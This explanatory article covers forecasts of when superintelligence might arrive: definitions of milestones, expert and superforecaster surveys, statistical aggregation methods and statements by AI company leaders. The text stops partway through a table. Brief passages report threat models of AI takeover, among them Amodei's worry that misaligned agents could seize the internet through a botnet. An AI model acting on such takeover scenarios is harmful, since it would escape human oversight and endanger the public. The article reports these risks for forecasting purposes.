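# When superintelligence will arrive: the forecasts, the argument from scaling laws, and the record of past predictions

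## What counts as superintelligence, and what a forecast date means

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built it. The idea is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design better machines than itself. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies now publish dates for the arrival of superintelligence, or for the milestones just before it, ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century.

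Much of that spread is real disagreement, such as over how far AI will keep improving as companies put more computing power into training it. But some of it comes from people using the same word for different events, or naming a year without saying what probability they attach to it, so one person who says 2027 and another who says 2035 may hold the same view.

### The milestones

Most published dates refer to one of six milestones. The wording for two of them comes from surveys of AI researchers. The most careful definitions of the other four come from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, and the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

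| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Match skilled humans across most cognitive work; the exact bar varies | Nearly everyone, company leaders included |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Surveys of AI researchers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Take over every occupation completely | The same surveys |
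| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do AI research so well that a company would sooner rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI | AI Futures Project |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Far surpass the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | Nearly everyone, with different tests |

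The table runs very roughly from easier to harder, and the order breaks down in places.

AGI is the loosest of the six terms. Genewein and colleagues define it as about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things, because current models already are. AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word, but when it charts its members' "AGI" forecasts over the years, it counts TED-AI as AGI. So "AGI by 2030" can refer to a machine about as able as an ordinary person, or to one that matches the leading specialist in nearly every field.

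HLMI and FAOL concern what machines could do, whether or not employers choose to use them. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to fill every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But AI Futures Project notes that researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, which suggests that the wording of a question can strongly affect the answer.

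The SAR milestone is narrower because it covers only AI research. This combines coding with what AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the 2025 model, the AI has to match the best human researchers' taste using 1% of the company's computing power and do all the coding using another 5%. A system that needed far more computing power to do the same work would not qualify.

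To define TED-AI, the group imagines placing the system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to automate them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

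Suppose a company trains a system that designs and runs AI experiments better than any human researcher but is poor at interpreting images. The company could let its research staff go, so the system is an SAR. It could not replace a remote radiologist or an architect's draughtsman, and if enough remote jobs depend on sight, it isn't a TED-AI. Now suppose its successor sees well and passes the TED-AI test. If it still can't fit a boiler or turn a patient in bed, the survey researchers' FAOL has not arrived. The milestones may therefore not arrive in the table's order, because one that includes manual work could come after superintelligence, which concerns only cognitive tasks.

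AI Futures Project defines ASI by a distance. The gap between an ASI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. To measure this, the group asks what percentile of the relevant human population a given ability corresponds to, and converts the percentile into standard deviations above the median, written $s$. The condition is then

$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

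The formula makes the idea precise but not easy to check. Since $s_{\text{median}}$ is zero, an ASI must be three times as far above the median as the best human. If the best human in some profession is three standard deviations above the median, the ASI must be nine above it, a level that a normal distribution assigns to roughly one person in nine quintillion. No population is that large, so the group speaks of drawing people from parallel Earths.

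Genewein and colleagues set an apparently higher bar for ASI by comparing the machine with a collective of experts instead of the best individual. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and it takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The humans have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could pass any test by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. A system that only matches experts in all areas would fall between their AGI and their ASI, which is roughly where TED-AI belongs.

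Behind these informal definitions stands a formal one, the Legg–Hutter score, which measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count more. Nobody can compute the score, but Genewein and colleagues use it to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI some way along, ASI well beyond it, and at the end AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer can fully run. They therefore need no sharp thresholds, which is reasonable for discussing how AI might develop but less helpful for judging whether a forecast came true.

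In ordinary debate, people blur these terms together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a widely read commentary on AI news, applies "superintelligence" both to a system that can fully automate AI research and to one that can do all digital tasks. He also lists other events people may mean when they discuss timelines: an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. Someone who expects the first of these events in 2028 might expect the last in 2040, or not at all.

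### What a date leaves out

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. People usually summarize it with a few dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which they give it a 10% and a 90% chance. The mode, or modal year, is the most likely year.

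The mode and the median of a forecast can be years apart. At the start of 2026, an imaginary forecaster might give superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving that year, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 46% spread thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, although the forecaster sees an 84% chance that superintelligence will not arrive then. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

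Real distributions for AI have this lopsided shape. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, gave dates for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. AI Futures Project reported his 10th percentile as mid-2027, his median as mid-2032 and his 90th percentile as 2085. The first two dates are five years apart and the last two more than fifty. The early dates are close together because the event cannot happen in the past, but there is no limit on how late it could happen. Investment or chip production might slow, training data might run short, or present methods might lack something that takes decades to find. Lifland had also set his median later than his model's output, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

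Compounding growth widens the range further, since a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the date. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making". That seems right if the median is given alone. Lifland's median was 2032, but he gave a 10% chance that the system would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2085. Someone planning around 2032 would be badly placed in either case.

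*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case of a forecast date being read without its probability distribution. It tells a detailed story in which coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would probably happen in 2027, but that was the team's most likely year, and their medians were later. Scott Alexander, who did much of the writing, explained at publication in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was at work. They kept the original year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go slower.

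The confusion had consequences when the group published new forecasts at the end of 2025. Several newspapers compared the old modal year with a new median, and so reported a larger delay than anyone had announced. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group set median against median. Between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Some of the articles had also credited Kokotajlo with results from Lifland's settings of the model. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently. (Its members moved their dates again, and sharply, in November 2026.)

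Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, gives a very wide range for superintelligence. His January 2026 forecast reportedly put the 10th percentile at 2027 and the 90th at 2195. The range reflects uncertainty about both when AGI will arrive and how long superintelligence will take after that. A few weeks earlier, he had put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at 6%. If the two forecasts are consistent (he was using "AGI" loosely), they imply at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 but superintelligence still hasn't arrived by 2195. The group's simulations include such cases, in which the acceleration fizzles out and further progress has to wait for more computing power. In other runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months.

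### Conditions, and other people's medians

Many forecasts depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when repeating the forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) said that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The same post urges companies and governments to slow down, which would make the condition false.

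To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold and how likely the event is if it doesn't. Someone might give TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and think a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. AI Futures Project adopted a "no slowdown" condition only in the summer of 2026. Before that, its documentation implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of its members had been assuming they did not.

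A forecast conditional on superintelligence arriving before 2100 excludes the outcomes in which it arrives later or never. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2100. The median under that condition is the date by which the original probability reaches 40%, half of 80%. That date can be many years earlier than the unconditional median, the date by which it reaches 50%, even though the forecaster is no more optimistic about AI.

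A chart of survey respondents' median dates shows how much they disagree with one another, but not how unsure each of them is. If ten forecasters all gave a median of 2035, the chart would show a single spike, even if each had a 10th percentile of 2028 and a 90th percentile of 2090. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, has a wide range. His median for AI that could take over the world, or at least double the pace of scientific progress, is 2038, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in August 2026. Ord also said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

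Ord thinks that disagreement between experts should widen each expert's own range. *Broad Timelines* argues that a narrow forecast requires a person to assume that equally informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, even though those people will turn out to see more clearly about half the time. AI Futures Project gives the experts less weight because most of them do not seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI, and it prefers to build its own models. The two positions differ less in practice than they sound. Ord cites Kokotajlo as someone who already holds a broad distribution, which Ord splits by American presidential term: a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

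A forecast date needs a defined event and a probability. Croxton (2026), in *I was seriously wrong*, wrote for the news site Defense One in November under a headline in which experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That "may" would be true whether the probability was 5% or 60%. If "superintelligent" means a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues think 2027 is likely, on their condition, and Mowshowitz puts the probability somewhat under 50%. Neither estimate applies if it means a machine that can outdo tens of thousands of experts.

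## What surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters say

The longest series of forecasts that attach a probability to a defined event comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, asked people who publish AI research nearly the same questions. The four rounds had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Commentators often compare the results with forecasts from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of forecasting near-term political and economic events) and from the forecasting website Metaculus.

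The most recent median dates from these groups range from 2033 to 2116. Some of that gap comes from who answers, but a surprising amount comes from how the organisers phrase the question and combine the replies.

### Whom the researcher survey reaches

For the 2023 round, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could find contact details for from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The earlier rounds had drawn only on NeurIPS and ICML, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023, 15% of those contacted entered any answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends this rate as normal or better for such a long mailing list, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a rate of around 10% and another recent survey of AI researchers that got 4%.

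A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce that risk, the team paid respondents $50, sent many reminders and described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average, and those who did take part expected HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) earlier than other respondents. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts cannot have made up much of the sample.

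These checks address bias in who replies, but they can do little about bias in who becomes an AI researcher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of the field may include too many people who are optimistic about its potential. Someone who expected little from AI would be less likely to make a career of it.

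Each person receives a random selection of the survey's questions, which lets the team ask more questions and test several wordings of the same one. Because the wordings are assigned at random, the groups that see them should hold much the same views on average. If two wordings produce very different dates, the wording is almost certainly the reason. Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the survey team's figure of 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023.

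### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent who gets a question about timing makes three estimates. Half estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

To combine the two halves, the team has to turn every set of three points into a full curve. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the procedure. A computer fits each respondent's answers with a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that begin at zero and can have a long tail to the right. Two numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$, determine the curve. If the respondent gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the times $t_1, t_2, t_3$, the computer looks for the values of $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise

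$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i - F(t_i; k, \theta)\bigr)^2$$

where $F$ is the probability that the milestone arrives by a given time. The team then averages the curves of all $n$ respondents, one year at a time:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j(t)$$

The published median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It can be a year that no respondent wrote down.

Averaging probabilities is more complicated than averaging years, but a few extreme answers distort the result much less, because no probability can exceed 100%. In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL, in which machines can take over every occupation) gave a median answer of 70 years. Their mean answer was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

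Adamczewski redid the whole calculation in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) to see how much these choices matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points, and the fitting method often matched two and largely ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. The group result hardly changed, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

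The choice between a mean and a median across respondents made a larger difference. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. The mean is higher than the median for early dates, when most people are doubtful and a few are confident. It falls below the median for later dates, because a few people remain doubtful after most have become nearly certain that HLMI will have arrived. The median therefore produces a steeper curve, with less chance of a very early or very late date. Adamczewski used the median largely because it gives the same answer whether one combines years or probabilities, and reported "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

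### How the dates moved

The median for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but 2047 in the October 2023 survey. The date for FAOL moved even more between the last two surveys, from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the 2022 survey closed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers advice charity, takes the earlier dates as a sign that language models surprised researchers as much as everyone else. That seems the most likely explanation, although the 2023 survey also covered more venues, so the two surveys sampled slightly different populations.

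When results from before 2016 are included, the forecast dates do not move steadily closer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey first published in short form in 2014. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents gave earlier dates than the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2016 and 2022, and about the same date as those it surveyed in 2023. The comparison is loose because the survey used different questions and different groups of experts from ESPAI.

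The most recent ESPAI round dates from December 2024, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI Impacts released the results 21 months later, in September 2026. Its summary page is headlined "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no year for HLMI or FAOL. Todd reports one answer from the full results, the researchers' median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

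### One event, several dates

The 2023 survey's medians for HLMI and FAOL lie 69 years apart, when FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may picture a world in which machines do every task better but people keep certain jobs, such as the priesthood. If so, they misread the instructions. For both milestones, the survey team told them to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would actually do. 80,000 Hours also says that respondents may not have thought very carefully.

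Adamczewski points out two further differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could take over several particular occupations. Thinking about surgeons first may make people more alert to obstacles than considering "every task" in the abstract. This could easily push the answers later, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

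The answers about one occupation conflict with the answers about HLMI. In 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher saw a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. Among researchers who gave probabilities for HLMI, the median was 10% within ten years and 30% within twenty. A machine that outperforms people at every task can do an AI researcher's job, so the probability for that job should have been at least as high as the one for HLMI, but over twenty years it was only a third as high.

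Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In two groups drawn from the same population and asked about HLMI, those who named a year for a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, or 2043. Those asked for probabilities gave 30% for 2043 and did not reach 50% until 40 years out, or 2063.

Throughout the survey, respondents who gave years predicted earlier dates than those who gave probabilities. For example, those who gave probabilities thought machines had an even chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, while about 85% of those who gave years put the even chance at 2043 or sooner.

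Part of the reason may be that a sceptic asked for a probability can answer 0%, and many did. The median answer for FAOL within ten years was zero. A sceptic asked for a year has to invent one, and unless it is absurdly distant, the answer will look like that of someone who expects the event. This would make the dates from the fixed-probability question too early. But people also tend to give round, low numbers for anything that sounds like science fiction, which would make the other half's answers too late. The usual 2047 figure blends the two sets of answers, and the survey doesn't establish which is closer to what researchers believe, or whether they hold a stable belief at all.

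Adamczewski also blends the HLMI and FAOL questions, treating them as two wordings of one question with equal weight because they describe nearly the same event. The combined curve, which uses the median instead of the mean, reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. This suggests that 2047 is an artefact of reporting only one of the two questions. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, Adamczewski found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

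One could object that blending two inconsistent answers gives a date that neither question produced. Adamczewski concedes this in a footnote and expresses moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement. The 2073 date is a fairer summary of the whole survey than 2047, but it is no better as evidence about AI. HLMI is also more relevant here because, as 80,000 Hours notes, AI's ability to do all tasks matters more than its filling all jobs for when AI research could speed up, and superintelligence depends heavily on that.

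Respondents disagree widely on any of these readings. When Adamczewski pooled the questions, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. On FAOL, one large group gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another gave probabilities near one, so rather few people hold views close to the average for those years. The average curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843.

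In charts of the earlier rounds, the narrow band around the average curve showed how precisely the team had measured the average. A hasty reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the entire chart.

### What the researchers expect after HLMI

HLMI is a lower bar than superintelligence, because a machine could do every job slightly better than people can without being far beyond the best of them. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers in the 2023 survey gave about a 50% chance that HLMI would lead to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do so faster still. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's older survey expected superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.

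Neither answer supports using 2047 as the researchers' date for superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 50% chance of leading to an explosion, whenever it arrives. That person sees only a 25% chance that HLMI will arrive by 2047 and lead to an explosion. Without an explosion, superintelligence may take decades longer. The researchers' median for superintelligence must therefore be later than their median for HLMI, possibly much later.

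### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

ESPAI contacts a new group of researchers each time, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel month after month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the American public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on the eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

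For this wave, AGI had to meet two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how well people performed in 2025. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is well above the median-human standard that Genewein and colleagues use for AGI, but it falls short of TED-AI, which has to match the top experts. (A footnote in the same post gives a different bar, the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so there is some doubt about what the panel had in mind.)

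The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year on the same assumption was slightly earlier, 2047.

The institute's own heading announces "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the condition. To remove the condition, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

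$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before } 2100)$$

The experts' overall chance of AGI is then 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8) on the conditional curve, halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. A straight line between those points puts the unconditional median at about 2057. This estimate is approximate, because the curve may not be straight and because multiplying the panel's two medians is not the same as multiplying each expert's figures and then taking the median. But it is a better answer than 2050 to the question most people have in mind.

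The institute also asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, which does not directly measure when a machine will first meet the definition. This rule is practical because someone has to decide whether a forecast came true, and no one can test a machine in every occupation. But it means that forecasters must also predict the panel's opinions. Experts might argue for years over whether a system beats a 90th-percentile lawyer, and one lagging occupation would be enough for a strict panellist to refuse to agree. They might also declare AGI too soon because of an impressive demonstration.

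The requirement that the system be on sale matters more for superintelligence. A company might build a machine that far surpasses the best researchers and keep it in-house to work on the next one. By LEAP's definition, AGI would not exist until the company or a rival sold something comparable at a moderate price, so superintelligence could come before AGI.

A similar question in an earlier wave caused a dispute. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. It reported the average answers as though they were the probabilities of the scenarios. In November 2025 a critic objected that a scenario can be the best match without coming true. If progress was between the moderate and rapid scenarios but slightly nearer to rapid, every panellist could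 choose "rapid" even though some of what it described had not happened. The institute agreed to correct the wording of its report.

The critic also doubted that the answers were probabilities. Suppose one panellist is sure that 30% of the panel will vote for rapid progress and 70% for moderate. That panellist writes 30% for the rapid scenario while thinking it has no chance of winning the vote. Another thinks there is a 30% chance that the entire panel will vote for it, and also writes 30%. Their views are very different, but averaging the answers hides this. The wave 8 question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. The critic also complained that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI by 2030, so panellists who expected much less had no scenario that fit their view.

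The institute reports a trend in how important panellists expect AI to be, but not in their AGI dates, because it had not asked for dates in this form at the start of the panel. Panellists gave probabilities for AI's level in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at 8 (of the century), agriculture at 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Level 8 replaced level 7 as the superforecasters' most common first choice.

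In the same wave, the experts gave AI an 11% chance, on average, of reaching level 10 by 2040. They gave roughly a 20% chance, by the calculation above, that the panel would recognise AGI by 2039. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a mean and the other comes from medians, but they suggest that a fair number of panellists think a machine better than most professionals at nearly all desk work would not have epochal effects, at least at first. People who expect AGI to turn quickly into superintelligence would find that view odd.

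Despite their reputation for caution about AI, superforecasters predicted slightly earlier dates than experts in wave 8 of the panel. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who registers, and its AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. According to 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. But over the year to February 2026, the 25% and 50% dates each moved two years later.

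The definition has four parts and is stricter than LEAP's in one respect and looser in another. It includes robotic skills, which LEAP's excludes and which lag behind the rest of AI. But 80,000 Hours points out that it doesn't test whether a system can work independently on long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. An AI might meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs or automate research. Those missing abilities are the most relevant to forecasting superintelligence.

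Even so, the definition can't explain all of the difference between Metaculus's forecasts and those of other groups. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters used the same definition, and their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with a strong interest in AI, also used that definition and gave a similar chance, about 28%, of AGI by 2030, 18 years sooner.

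Timing explains some of the difference between the two forecasts, because ChatGPT came out between them and Samotsvety had moved its dates considerably closer since 2022. The rest probably comes from who took part. Samotsvety's members had engaged with AI much more deeply, and one of the team's leaders was Eli Lifland, now of AI Futures Project. Metaculus members also seem unusually interested in AI.

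It is hard to say whether that interest should count as knowledge or as bias. People who study AI closely should know more about where it is heading, but people who already expect a great deal from AI are also the most likely to study it and make forecasts about it. The superforecasters of 2022 had less of that bias, and some of their predictions about the growth of computing power have since turned out wrong. These groups are skilled at forecasting elections, wars and economic figures a year or two ahead, but nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of a radically new technology decades ahead.

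### The public and the insiders

In October 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues published *The AI expectations gap*, a survey of staff at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and a sample of American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of the work they do now, while only 5% of American workers expected the same of their own jobs.

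These percentages are shares of respondents and don't measure how sure each respondent was. The 91% might include many who think a Nobel-level discovery slightly more likely than not. Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in the company's success, and many presumably chose to work there because they expected AI to go far. But they see new models before anybody else and use them all day. Their answers differ sharply from those of the wider field, even allowing for the different questions. In 2023 the median published researcher gave a 5% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033.

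The table gives the median dates from the surveys and panels. The dates are for different events, so they can't be compared directly, and none is for the arrival of superintelligence. All of these groups answered before November 2026. That month, Lifland and colleagues moved their own dates earlier after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past.

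| Population | Date asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups of experts (Müller and Bostrom) | Published 2014 and 2016 | High-level machine intelligence, in their own wording | About 2040–2050 |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | June–August 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | June–August 2022 | FAOL | 2164 |
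| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
| The same researchers, reanalysed by Adamczewski | October 2023 | HLMI and FAOL combined | 2073 |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize type | About 2054 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI, four-part definition including robotics | 2033 |
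| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 without the condition |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047 if before 2100 |

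## What company leaders, independent modellers and sceptics say

Individuals can revise their predicted dates faster than a team can run a survey, and several did so in November 2026. Their statements are harder to compare than survey answers because each person chooses which event to predict and how to word the prediction. Some of them also run companies whose value depends on how far AI advances.

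### Company leaders

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has given probabilities for when AI will reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields. This milestone is close to TED-AI, which matches the top experts. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that such systems might arrive within one to two years.

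Amodei gave the odds a month later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026), he was 90% confident that the country of geniuses would exist within ten years. He split the remaining 10% between shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to check. His hunch, to which he gave roughly even odds, was that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to three years. He therefore thought the essay's "one to two years" was possible, but his median was closer to the start of 2029.

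In the autumn, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei gave his February odds before he called for a slowdown, so they would need revising if governments adopted these limits.

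In October 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but that it might fail. OpenAI described the second system as one that could carry out larger research projects on its own. That is a lower bar than the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because a company could have the system OpenAI described and still want its human researchers. The targets are also weak evidence of how likely OpenAI is to succeed by those dates, since managers often set dates they expect to miss.

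At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. By AGI he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, said there that AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or by the end of 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. Only this last forecast clearly refers to superintelligence in the strict sense, and its threshold is higher than even the Google DeepMind report's standard of tens of thousands of experts.

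Overall, the leaders' dates have not moved much since April 2025, when Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. But all the dated statements above predate the summer of 2026, when Amodei says the pace changed.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind, four times

The AI Futures Project publishes the inputs to its forecasts along with the dates, so outsiders can see why each forecast changed. Most of its revisions concern the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff.

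| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
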